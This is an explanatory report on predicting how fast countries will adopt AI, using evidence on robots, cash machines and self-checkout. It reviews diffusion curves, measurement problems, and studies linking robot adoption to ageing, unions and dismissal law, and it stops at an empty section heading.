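# Forecasting how fast countries will adopt AI from how they adopted robots, cash machines and self-checkout

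## How the spread of a technology is measured and compared

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new machine or method from its first users to everyone who will eventually use it. Manufacturers, banks and supermarkets in any rich country could buy the same industrial robots, cash machines and self-checkout tills, yet countries adopted them at quite different speeds and with different amounts of protest. The usual explanations concern the rules and organisations that govern work, the age of the population, and shared attitudes and habits.

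Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request, is now spreading, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are following. If the same countries lead and trail with each technology, and for the same reasons, then the older machines are a guide to where AI will spread quickly and where people will resist it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, gives some reason to expect such a pattern. It found that the rankings of countries by level of adoption are very highly correlated across technologies. But its data cover rich and poor countries together, and rich countries may consistently rank above poor ones even if the order among the rich changes a lot from one technology to the next.

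### Start, speed and ceiling

People often use "adoption" to refer to two different quantities. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, illustrate the difference with payment cards. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder. A country can have a high share of cardholders but few transactions per cardholder.

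For the share of potential users who have taken something up, economists since Zvi Griliches's 1957 work on hybrid corn have used the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share using the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The year t0 is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The speed of adoption is r. Use takes about 4.4/r years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, so 11 years if r is 0.4 and 22 years if r is 0.2.

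A factor that holds a country back can affect when adoption starts, how fast it rises or where it levels off. A union veto might delay the start. Dismissal rules might slow the rise, because firms wait for workers to retire before replacing them. Customers who insist on a human cashier might lower the final level. The invented figures below show the percentage of firms using a machine in a leading country and in three countries that trail it.

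| Country | K | r | t0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 0.4 | 10 | 7 | 30 | 53 | 59 | 60 |
| Late start | 60 | 0.4 | 15 | 1 | 7 | 30 | 53 | 60 |
| Slow climb | 60 | 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 30 | 53 |
| Low ceiling | 14 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 |

The three trailing countries look identical in year 10, but by year 30 one has caught up, one has nearly caught up, and the third never will. More years of early data are of limited help in telling such countries apart. Well before its midpoint the curve is almost exponential, so a late start with a high ceiling fits the data about as well as an early start with a low one. Generative AI is at or near that stage in many countries.

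The logistic curve suits shares, which cannot pass 100%, much better than counts of machines per person. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, using measures that include how intensively each technology is used. The curve fitted badly in 53% of the pairs. For some technologies, including cash machines, the ceiling kept rising.

Gaps in technology use between countries can be measured in years. The "usage lag" is the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the US had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Because lags are in years, they are easy to compare across technologies such as computers and electricity. But the method needs a suitable leading country to compare others with. For robots, this would have to be a country other than the US,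 which has long trailed Japan.

### Counting robots, cash machines, self-checkout and AI

The standard measure of robot adoption is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Robot density rises when a country buys robots, but also when it loses factory jobs. Comin and Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, divided the number of robots by GDP instead, which lowers the ranking of countries with small manufacturing sectors.

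Cash machines are usually counted per 100,000 adults. A low figure may mean that a country adopted the machines late or that its people have stopped using cash. Self-checkout is the worst documented of the older technologies. Figures come mainly from retailers and market research firms, and may refer to the number of terminals shipped, the share of stores with at least one terminal, or the share of purchases that go through one. A chain with a single terminal in every store scores 100% on the second measure and perhaps very little on the third.

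Studies of AI adoption usually count people or firms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked workers in the US and six European countries "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then how long they spent using it. In early 2026, 43% of American respondents said yes, but time spent using it made up only 5.2% of all American working hours. The gap between the US and Europe is wider when measured by hours of use than by the share of workers who use it.

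Estimates from surveys of firms vary even more. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and counts any firm that uses at least one. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. This wording matters because, in Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any business purpose as use it for production. When the Census Bureau widened its question, it found that 17% of firms used AI. A survey of senior executives discussed by Bick and colleagues, which overrepresented large firms, put the American figure at 78%. Adoption rates in two countries can therefore be compared only if they come from the same survey or from nearly identical questions.

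AI agents will be even harder to count. Bick and colleagues point out that workers can report only the AI they know they are using, and an agent that an employer runs in the background may not receive any requests from workers.

### Labour institutions, demographics and norms

Labour institutions are the laws and organisations that govern hiring, firing and pay. Researchers usually measure employment protection, the legal limits on hiring and dismissal, with an OECD index. For unions, they use either the share of employees who are members or the share whose pay is set by a collective agreement. These shares can differ widely. In France, for example, few workers belong to a union but most are covered by a collective agreement. Works councils are elected bodies of employees with legal rights to be informed about workplace changes, to be consulted on them, or to approve them. A measure that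 records only whether a country has works councils misses differences in the strength of these rights.

The effect of labor institutions on adoption is unclear, because costly dismissals reduce what a firm saves by replacing a worker with a machine, while high union wages increase it.

The common demographic measure is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. Machines are worth more where workers are scarce, but age may have a different effect on the adoption of a tool that each worker chooses whether to use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites several studies in which older workers use generative AI less, so an ageing country could plausibly adopt robots early but chatbots late.

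Norms are shared attitudes and habits that affect use, such as trust in machines, a shop's trust in its customers, or attachment to cash. The evidence comes from opinion polls or from behaviour, such as the share of payments made in cash. Of the three groups, norms have the weakest measures, partly because using a technology can also change norms, as people who use a machine every day tend to get used to it.

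Opposition to a technology, or backlash, also takes several forms. Unions strike or bargain over new machines, legislatures restrict them, customers boycott them, and voters harmed by them may turn to protest parties. Strikes and laws leave records, but shoppers who quietly avoid a machine mostly do not. If a country has no protests, people there may accept the machines, or firms may have expected trouble and never installed them.

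### What a comparison of countries can support

The standard tool is a cross-country regression. Each country is one observation, and the researcher looks for the weights that best fit an equation such as

adoption = a + b1 × employment protection + b2 × old-age ratio + b3 × trust + error

The weight b2 is the difference in adoption that goes with a one-point difference in the old-age ratio, between countries alike in the other two respects. This difference may not be caused by ageing. Suppose older countries also happen to have larger car industries, and car makers buy most of the robots. Then b2 will include some adoption that is due to the car industry. This is called confounding, and adding the car industry to the equation removes only the confounding from that source.

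An instrumental variable helps researchers deal with unmeasured confounders. It affects the suspected cause, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Birth rates several decades ago, for example, help determine how old the workforce is now, and today's robot prices cannot have influenced them. If countries that age because of those birth rates buy more robots, there is a stronger case that ageing increases robot adoption. However, past birth rates may also have affected robot purchases in other ways, such as through schooling or savings, and the data alone cannot rule that out.

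When two technologies are measured in different units, a rank correlation can compare them using only the order of countries. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n countries whose ranks differ by d, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). If five countries rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on robots and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on AI, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. With only five countries, a random order would give a correlation at least this high one time in fifteen.

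The small number of countries limits regressions in the same way. A regression with thirty factors can fit thirty countries perfectly even if none of the factors matter. A common rule of thumb is about ten observations per factor, which allows about three factors for thirty countries. A researcher who tests twenty irrelevant factors one by one should expect one of them to pass the usual 5% test by chance. Some factors also nearly always occur together, such as strong unions, high trust and wide use of computers in the Nordic countries, and no regression can separate their effects. Large surveys do not remove the problem. Henseke has answers from about 36,600 workers, but the sample for any question about national institutions is only 35 countries.

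### The long-run record

The broadest evidence on national differences comes from studies by the economists Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Martí Mestieri. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies, from textile spindles to the internet, in 139 countries and estimated an average lag of 42 years.

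Most of these lags are estimated from the shape of each country's adoption curve rather than from a recorded date of first use. The curve is steep soon after a technology arrives and flattens later, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have begun recently. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn use this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the US, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Intensity is the difference in the curves' height that remains after adjusting for national income and the lag. Both estimates assume that the curve bends in the same way everywhere, an assumption that Comin and Mestieri could not reject in 94% of cases.

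The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shrunk from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags shrank faster outside the West, so arrival dates converged, but intensity of use diverged. Non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and this relative intensity falls by about 0.5% for each year later the technology was invented, which compounds to almost 40% over a century.

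A recent update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), adds electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network, and finds that the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries narrows for technologies invented after 1990. However, all of those post-1990 technologies are mobile networks, measured by how many people live within reach of a signal. That is closer to availability than to use, so the finding is weak evidence that poorer countries will use AI as heavily as rich ones. There is better evidence that AI arrives quickly across countries, since the American share of worldwide traffic to generative AI tools fell from over 70% at launch to around 25% within a month. Differences between countries will therefore lie mostly in how fast AI use grows after it arrives and the level it eventually reaches.

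Rich countries usually adopt first. Among 23 industrial economies, Comin and Hobijn found a correlation of around 0.8 between GDP per person and adoption of telephones, televisions and cars. For most technologies, the link weakened as the technology matured, so institutions, age and norms may explain why equally rich countries settle at different levels. Adoption tended to be faster in countries with more schooling and openness to trade, and slower in those with effective legislatures, which is consistent with threatened groups winning protection through politics.

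The leading countries also change over time. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies as quickly as the US. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in adoption lags to the technology, 18% to the country and 11% to both jointly, with 17% unexplained. Differences between technologies don't matter in a forecast for just one, and the remaining variation is split about evenly between how early or late a country generally adopts and factors specific to that country and that technology.

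The same authors' 2003 study also finds that countries that used an earlier technology heavily tend to use its successor more, as with telegrams and telephones. They arranged their technologies in such sequences, except that they treated neither industrial robots nor personal computers as a successor to the other. Generative AI is a successor to the computer, and Henseke accordingly finds that European workers in suitable jobs are more likely to take it up in countries where more people regularly use computers at work. Robots have no such direct link to AI, so a country's record with them can help predict its use of AI only through causes that the two technologies share.

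## Industrial robots and ageing workforces

An ageing workforce might be one reason countries adopt both robots and AI, and economists have tested its effect on robots in detail. The idea is that firms buy machines to do manual factory work where people of the right age to do it become scarce.

### Where the robots are

Most robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that surveys robot suppliers worldwide. It released its robot density figures for 2025 in November 2026. The trade publications Interempresas and Evertiq reported them in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* and *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), respectively. The table shows them alongside the federation's 2024 figures.

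| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| Sweden | 377 | 392 |
| Denmark | 329 | 352 |
| United States | 307 | 323 |
| Canada | 241 | 242 |
| China | 166 | 193 |
| World | 132 | 152 |

The ranking of countries by robot density is more reliable than the year-to-year changes. South Korea's density fell by 13%, although its factories installed about 30,000 robots in 2025, close to their usual number since 2019. The world average rose by 15%, but the number of robots in operation rose by only 9%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Revised counts of employees probably explain much of both changes in density.

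A revision of this kind certainly explains China's fall in the ranking. In the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China ranked third in the world for 2023, with a density of 470. A year later it ranked 22nd, with 166, although it had more robots. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael traced the error to the number of employees. The federation had counted only those in urban, non-private companies, a category left over from the planned economy. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees in companies of all kinds, which lowers the 2023 density to 167. These figures imply that the old count included only about 37 million people.

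China is nevertheless the largest buyer. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, up from 54% in 2024. The US came next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, but its manufacturing workforce is so large that it still has far fewer robots per employee than the US.

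### Why ageing might lead to automation

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) start from a model with two groups of workers. Workers aged 21 to 55, whom they call middle-aged, do production tasks that require strength and dexterity, while those aged 56 and over do support and service work. Real workers move between the two kinds of work gradually, but the division is roughly right. In US census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55.

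As a population ages, the number of middle-aged workers falls relative to the number of older ones, and production wages rise. For each task that a machine can do, a firm compares two costs. If W is the wage, A is a worker's productivity relative to the machine's, and P is the cost of renting the machine, the firm automates the task when

W / A > P

Suppose a robot makes a weld for €1, and a worker who earns €30 an hour makes 40 welds an hour. The worker's welds cost €0.75 each, so the firm has no reason to buy the robot. If a shortage of welders raises the wage to €44, each of the worker's welds costs €1.10, and the robot is now cheaper than the worker even though its performance and price haven't changed.

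Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent machines for tasks that no machine can yet do, so ageing countries should develop and export more automation technology as well as use more of it. The model predicts that ageing will have the largest effect on automation in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and in those whose tasks suit machines. In the industries best suited to machines, output per worker should rise relative to other industries, while the share of income that goes to workers should fall.

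Other kinds of labour shortage have had similar effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Clemens, Lewis and Postel, who found that excluding Mexican seasonal workers from US farms led farmers to adopt mechanical harvesters. They also cite Lewis, who found that metalworking and equipment plants automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. In both cases the shortage came from lower immigration, so the argument that scarce labour encourages automation does not depend only on comparisons between old and young countries.

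### The comparison of 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They include the later years, which are United Nations forecasts, because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think about the workers it will be able to hire in the future.

The outcome is the average yearly increase in robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014. "Industrial" here covers mining, construction and utilities as well as manufacturing. The calculation uses the 1990 number of workers throughout, so job losses cannot raise the figure. In the faster-ageing half of the sample, robots per thousand workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05, compared with a rise from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

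The table gives the estimated effect of ageing with progressively more controls. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate about twice its standard error or more passes the usual 5% test.

| Controls | All 60 countries | 31 OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.78 (0.23) | 1.11 (0.36) |
| Plus income, population, schooling and initial age mix | 0.73 (0.22) | 0.97 (0.30) |
| Plus initial robots and size of manufacturing | 0.59 (0.23) | 0.74 (0.29) |
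| Plus changes in schooling and women's employment | 0.53 (0.18) | 0.65 (0.21) |

Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer the second row, because the number of robots a country had in 1993 may already reflect ageing in the 1980s. All eight estimates are statistically significant, but the effect is about a third smaller in the bottom row than in the top row. The effect also remains after controlling for union bargaining, employment protection and labour taxes, all of which are associated with more robots.

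In a regression with no other factors, ageing explains 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption, although the paper's introduction also gives the share as "close to a half". Ageing and region together explain 48%.

The choice of age measure matters too. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added a dependency ratio that compares people over 65 with everyone younger, it had no significant effect alongside their own measure. Total population growth did not matter either once they accounted for the population's age mix. By contrast, Abeliansky and Prettner (2017) linked robots to slow population growth. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, the usual old-age dependency ratio is a poor predictor of robot adoption, because it mostly counts people who have already retired.

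### Germany and the United States

In Germany, the ratio of older to middle-aged people was on course to rise by 0.51 between 1990 and 2025, or 51 more older people for every 100 middle-aged ones. The American figure was 0.28, which makes the difference 0.23. With the preferred coefficient of 0.73, the predicted gap between the two countries is

- 0.73 × 0.23 ≈ 0.17 robots per thousand workers per year
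- 0.17 × 21 years ≈ 3.5 robots per thousand workers by 2014

Acemoglu and Restrepo round the difference in ageing to 0.20 and calculate that it accounts for about three robots, or half of the actual gap in adoption. This implies an actual gap of about six robots, and with the unrounded difference ageing accounts for almost 60% of it. But the coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 1.16, so ageing could account for anything from a quarter to nine-tenths of the gap.

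The MIT News article *Study: As a population gets older, automation accelerates* gives a figure of 80%, from a version of the regression that puts more weight on countries with more manufacturing. The figure of half is safer, because Germany and the US are among the largest manufacturers and so help determine the coefficient that is meant to explain the difference between them.

### Birth rates and timing

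Robots could also affect ageing. If robots reduce factory jobs, young migrants may go elsewhere, leaving an older population. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates between 1950 and 1984 as an instrument for ageing. The coefficient hardly changed, rising from 0.73 to 0.78.

Among the OECD countries, these birth rates are a fairly weak instrument for ageing, scoring 7.8 on the usual measure of strength against a rule of thumb of at least 10. Replacing them with a single instrument, the percentage fall in birth rates between 1960 and 1980, raises the score to 29.9 and the coefficient to 1.28. Migration in response to robots is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

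The timing also fits the explanation that ageing leads countries to adopt robots. Ageing from 1990 to 2015 and expected ageing from 2015 to 2025 predict robot adoption after 1993 about equally well, but ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict it. If the real cause were some long-standing feature of countries with low birth rates, the earlier ageing would probably have predicted robot adoption too.

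A more demanding test compares each country with itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo split the data into 1993–2005 and 2005–2014 and asked whether robot adoption sped up where ageing did. This removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as a long engineering tradition. The coefficient was 0.92 with a standard error of 0.48, just short of significance at the 5% level. The published table has the same numbers for the ordinary and the instrumented regressions, so one set must be a misprint. The accompanying statistics suggest that 0.92 is the instrumented estimate.

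### Industries, machinery and American local areas

Comparing industries within countries is a better test of the mechanism, because a general national taste for robots should affect all industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo used yearly robot installations in 19 industries in 58 countries to estimate what happens when the number of older people per 100 middle-aged people rises by 10. The increase leads to 0.25 more robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, and 0.05 more in textiles, which rely on them much less. The effect is also larger in industries such as metal products, where robots can do more of the work, than in agriculture.

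These contrasts remain when each country has its own baseline, so a policy that encourages robots equally in every industry cannot explain them. The 58-country analysis lacks good employment figures for each industry, so it divides by the average size of an industry instead. In 24 countries with better figures, the contrast between industries suited and unsuited to robots is still clear, but the contrast based on reliance on middle-aged workers becomes small and statistically insignificant in most of the instrumented regressions. This weakens the support for a theory about a shortage of middle-aged workers, although a sample of 24 countries may be too small to detect the effect.

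Data on wages and output also support the theory. Ageing raises manufacturing wages relative to other wages, as expected if production workers are becoming scarce. A ten-point increase in ageing also raises output per worker by 16% over 12 years in the industries best suited to robots, compared with those least suited. Ageing lowers workers' share of income in industries with more scope for robots, though this result depends on how that scope is measured.

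Acemoglu and Restrepo found no consistent relationship between a rise in women's share of the workforce and the adoption of robots, a result they call potentially puzzling. Women are less likely than men to do blue-collar work, so a rise in their share should also make production workers relatively scarce and lead to more robots. Rising education is associated with more robots in OECD countries, but it explains much less than ageing does.

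#### Machinery and patents

If ageing makes manual workers scarce, it should increase demand for robots and other machines that replace them, but not for machines in general. Trade data from 129 countries mostly show this pattern. Countries that aged faster imported more industrial robots, numerically controlled machines, automatic welders, and weaving and knitting machines, relative to their other imports of equipment and materials. They did not import more manual machine tools, tractors, computers, vending machines or laundry machines. The results for vending and laundry machines also count against the idea that older customers simply want more automated services.

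The result for computers matters for any forecast of AI because computers are its closest predecessor in the long-run data. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that computers often help people do their existing tasks rather than replace those people. Such a technology need not spread faster in ageing countries.

Ageing explains more than 20% of the variation in robot imports. It explains about half of the variation in robot exports across 103 countries, including Japan. Across 69 countries, it also explains 35% of the variation in robotics patents as a share of all patents granted in the US. Patents for computers, nanotechnology and pharmaceuticals do not show a similar increase with ageing. The evidence on patents is weaker than the evidence on exports, because with the most controls the instrumented estimate is no longer significant for all 69 countries, although it is for the OECD countries.

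Countries that aged early have thus supplied robots to the rest of the world. In 2017, Germany and Japan made more than 80% of the robots installed worldwide. Their share has since fallen. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 robots to their home market, about a third of all installations worldwide.

#### American local areas

Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared 722 commuting zones, the areas within which Americans live and work. Robot counts don't exist for such small areas, so they used the presence of robot integrators, the firms that install and maintain robots. An extra 10 points of ageing raised the chance that an area had an integrator by 6.45 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 20%.

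This estimate depends heavily on the birth-rate instrument. Without it, the increase is about 1.5 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected a difference because Americans move between local areas much more often than people move between countries. An area with a thriving factory attracts young workers, which hides the effect of ageing on robot adoption. The local comparison is still useful because all the areas share the same federal labour law and national culture.

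### Other explanations

Car and electronics factories use a large share of the world's robots, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) attributes South Korea's lead to its strength in these two industries. In the US, car makers installed 13,500 of the 38,000 robots added in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). A country's mix of industries can make a large difference to its robot density even if every factory of a given type is equally automated. If car plants everywhere had 1,500 robots per 10,000 employees and other factories had 150, a country with 15% of its manufacturing employees in car plants would have a density of about 350, and one with 5% would have about 220.

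The car industry could therefore confound the effect of ageing, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that faster-ageing countries install more robots within the same industry, so the mix of industries cannot be the whole explanation. However, their 19 industries are so broad that "electronics" can mean an automated chip plant in one country and assembly by hand in another.

A few countries may also have too much influence on the result. South Korea was both the fastest-ageing country in the sample and the one that added the most robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried several ways of reducing the influence of such countries, and the estimates were sometimes smaller but always significant. Japan, often cited as the obvious example of an ageing country with many robots, is not in the main sample because the official definition of a robot there changed in 2000. The preferred regression has about a dozen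 factors, counting the regions, so even 60 countries leave only about five per factor, half of what the common rule of thumb recommends.

State support is harder to assess because the main regressions include no measure of robot subsidies. China adopted a national robotics strategy about ten years ago, and the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits it for the country's success in modernising its industry, according to the Global Times article *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). She may be right, but without a comparison to similar industries or regions that received less support, nobody can say how many robots Chinese firms would have bought anyway.

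Subsidies could weaken the evidence that ageing drives robot adoption if governments in ageing countries happened to support the industries best suited to robots. Neither the instrument nor the comparison of industries would rule that out. But if governments subsidise robots because workers are becoming scarce, the subsidies are one way ageing leads to automation.

Robot counts also do not reflect differences in quality. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the cost of an industrial robot at between $50,000 and $120,000, but measures of robot density count every robot equally. Their import data are in dollars, which gives expensive robots more weight. Ageing also accounts for about half of the gap between Germany and the US in those data, so differences in quality probably do not explain the main result, though they may still distort the ranking of individual countries.

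Recent figures fit the theory less well than the study's robot data, which end in 2014. South Korea, Germany and Japan remain near the top of the ranking, but they were already well ahead by then. In 2025, installations fell by 19% in Japan, 8% in Germany and 1% in South Korea, while they rose by 12% in the US, 20% in China and 15% in India, which has a much younger population. A single year's change may mostly reflect when car makers invested. But South Korean installations have been flat since 2019, and German ones grew by only 2% a year between 2020 and 2025. The leading countries may be approaching a limit, in which case ageing would explain which countries automated early better than it explains which are adding robots fastest now.

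### Robots that fill vacancies

Ageing may also affect how much robots harm workers. In MIT News, Acemoglu distinguishes between firms that buy robots because they cannot find enough workers and firms that buy them to cut costs. He suggests that this difference could explain why workers in South Korea, Japan and Germany have fared better than those in the US, despite having more robots around them.

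The model shows why this could happen. In an ageing country, the shortage of workers first raises wages, and firms respond by adopting robots. The robots may hold wages back, but cannot push wages below their original level, because the extra automation would then be unprofitable. In a country without such a shortage, better robots from abroad can replace workers whose wages had not risen, so wages and employment can fall. In American commuting zones more exposed to robots, people aged 35 to 54 bore most of the losses in jobs and pay, while those over 55 were little affected.

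If this is correct, high robot density alone is a poor guide to how much protest to expect. But Acemoglu offers it only as a potential explanation, and a comparison of four countries cannot establish it. German workers also have works councils and stronger unions than American workers, and these may have protected them whatever their employers' reasons for buying robots.

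## Industrial robots, unions and job protection

Ageing accounts for perhaps half of the gap in robots between Germany and the US, so labour institutions may explain some of the rest. German workers have stronger unions and more protection against dismissal than American workers, and Germany has more robots. But South Korea has the most robots of any country, and only about one in eight of its employees belongs to a union. In theory, unions and job protection could either raise or lower the number of robots.

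### Why protection could work either way

Job protection makes it more expensive to replace a worker. Suppose a robot costs €100,000 and saves €40,000 a year in wages. It pays for itself in two and a half years. If the firm must also pay €60,000 to the worker it dismisses, recovering the total cost takes four years. If it cannot dismiss the worker at all, the robot saves nothing until that person retires or moves to another job in the firm. A union can lengthen the delay by striking, or take part of the gain by demanding higher pay once the robot is in place.

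On the other hand, unions raise wages, and a robot saves more where wages are higher. Job protection also removes an advantage that workers have over robots, because a firm with flexible contracts can lay off staff in a recession but is stuck with its robots. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) cites a model by Fornino and Manera in which people keep working alongside robots only if labour law lets firms adjust their staffing easily enough.

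Unions may also welcome robots that take over heavy or dangerous work. They have more reason to resist if the robots replace unskilled members and leave skilled ones better off, since the two groups then have less in common.

### The holdup argument

Suppose a car maker buys presses that stamp the body of one model, and then negotiates pay. The presses are worth little to anyone else, so if workers went on strike, the firm could neither use them nor sell them for much. Workers can therefore demand higher pay than they could have before the firm bought the presses. Economists call this holdup, and they call the unrecoverable part of the investment a sunk cost.

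Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, builds a model of robot adoption on this idea. In simplified notation, the wage is

w = β × [R − (1 − σ)C]

Here R is the revenue from one worker and their machinery, and C is the cost of that machinery. The firm would lose a share σ of this cost if production stopped. Workers' bargaining power, β, is the share of the sum in brackets that they win, and it rises with union strength and legal protection. If R is 100 and C is 60, the firm's profit after paying for the machinery and the worker is as follows.

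| Share of machinery cost that is sunk | Profit if β = 0.3 | Profit if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 20 |
| Half | 19 | 5 |
| All | 10 | −10 |

A firm that foresees the loss in the bottom right corner will not buy the machinery. It may buy robots instead, because they do the work without workers who could strike. Presidente argues that robots carry little risk of holdup, since a firm can reprogramme them for other tasks, sell them second-hand or rent them instead of buying them.

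The model therefore predicts that strong labour institutions lead firms to buy more robots but less of the ordinary machinery that needs workers to run it. Both effects should be largest in industries with high sunk costs. According to Traverso and colleagues, General Motors and Fiat, for example, automated heavily in the 1980s to weaken union representatives' control of the factory floor, and both ended up with more automation than they could use well.

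### Bargaining power and robots in 35 countries

Presidente tested the predictions on 18 industries in 35 OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. He measured sunk costs by the second-hand share of the equipment that each American industry bought in 1994. Equipment is probably hard to resell in an industry where firms buy little of it second-hand. Car making and chemicals have the highest sunk costs on this measure, and construction has the lowest. He then dropped the US from the sample and asked whether industries with high sunk costs buy especially many robots in countries whose institutions favour workers.

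The table compares a country that scores 1 on each institution with one that scores 0, for an industry whose sunk costs are one standard deviation above average. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Institution | Extra robots bought per year per 1,000 employees | Difference in total investment per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rights in the constitution | 0.23 (0.11) | −23% |
| Strong employee representation | 0.40 (0.17) | −22% |
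| Share of employees in a union | −0.08 (0.17) | −6% |
| Share covered by collective agreements | 0.27 (0.15) | −9% |

The estimates for representation, constitutional rights and coverage fit the theory, although Presidente marks only the one for representation as significant at the 5% level. Few countries are as far apart as 0 and 1 on these measures. A more typical difference in any of the three corresponds to 0.07 or 0.08 extra robots a year, about a sixth of the average purchase of 0.47. The falls in total investment are statistically significant for constitutional rights and representation.

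Union membership has no detectable effect. This makes sense if firms respond to whether a union sets the wages they pay, which in countries such as France depends little on how many workers are members.

Because the test compares industries within the same country, it cannot show whether strong institutions raise a country's total number of robots. The results may also mainly reflect where car plants automate most, since car makers have nearly half of all the robots in the OECD and their sunk costs are among the highest.

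Presidente compared 53 rich and developing countries and found that differences in labour institutions in 1994 explain up to 34% of the variation in how many robots countries added per worker between 1995 and 2013. He attributes slightly more to demographic trends. Countries with strong employee representation had twice the average number of robots per worker. He also found that robots spread faster in the countries and industries that had lost more time to strikes before 1995, as the holdup argument predicts.

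These comparisons of whole countries are weaker evidence than the comparison of industries, because a large car industry could explain both strong unions and many robots. Presidente accepts that his results do not necessarily show cause and effect.

### Dismissal law in 19 countries

Traverso and colleagues studied dismissal law rather than unions, and their main result was in the opposite direction. Their sample covers eight broad industries in 18 European countries and the US. They scored each country's law as it stood in 2006 from 0 to 1 by averaging the scores for nine provisions, such as notice periods, compensation and whether courts normally reinstate unfairly dismissed workers. On the provision for substantive limits to dismissal, France scored 1, the UK 0.5 and the US 0.

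Over the next ten years, industries added an average of about six robots per thousand workers. (The paper's unit is "per worker", which cannot be right.) In a typical industry, a country whose dismissal law was one standard deviation stricter added about 4.4 fewer robots per thousand workers, which is a very large difference compared with the average increase.

The difference was about 5.0 robots in the least capital-intensive industries and only 2.4 in the most capital-intensive, where it was no longer statistically significant. Traverso and colleagues conclude that firing costs make investing in robots riskier, but that robots also replace workers who could hold up an expensive plant. The second motive only partly offsets the first. The researchers estimate that strict dismissal law would lead to more robots only in industries whose capital is worth more than 2.7 times their annual sales,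 and nine-tenths of the sample is below about 1.5.

Traverso and colleagues suggest that strict job protection laws may eventually encourage the use of robots, as robots become better substitutes for people. Robots improved during the decade, and the extra incentive in capital-intensive industries grew from 4.0 in 2006–2011 to 6.2 in 2011–2016. But the laws' deterrent effect grew by a similar proportion, from 14.0 to 23.6, so the level of capital at which the two balance did not fall.

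They also argue that only substantive limits on dismissal matter, not procedures such as giving notice. This is less certain than it seems, because the estimated effect of procedural rules is no smaller, only much less precise. Limits on fixed-term contracts have the same relationship with robots as dismissal law does. Legal protection for unions and strikes has no clear relationship with robots once the comparison allows for differences between industries and legal traditions.

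The main weakness is the sample. It leaves out Japan and South Korea, and the fullest regression has nine national factors for 19 countries, or about two countries per factor. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 60 countries found the opposite, with stricter employment protection associated with more robots. Their comparison covers different years and more countries, and it measures employment law differently. No study has yet shown which of these differences explains the opposite results.

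### Employee representation in the workplace

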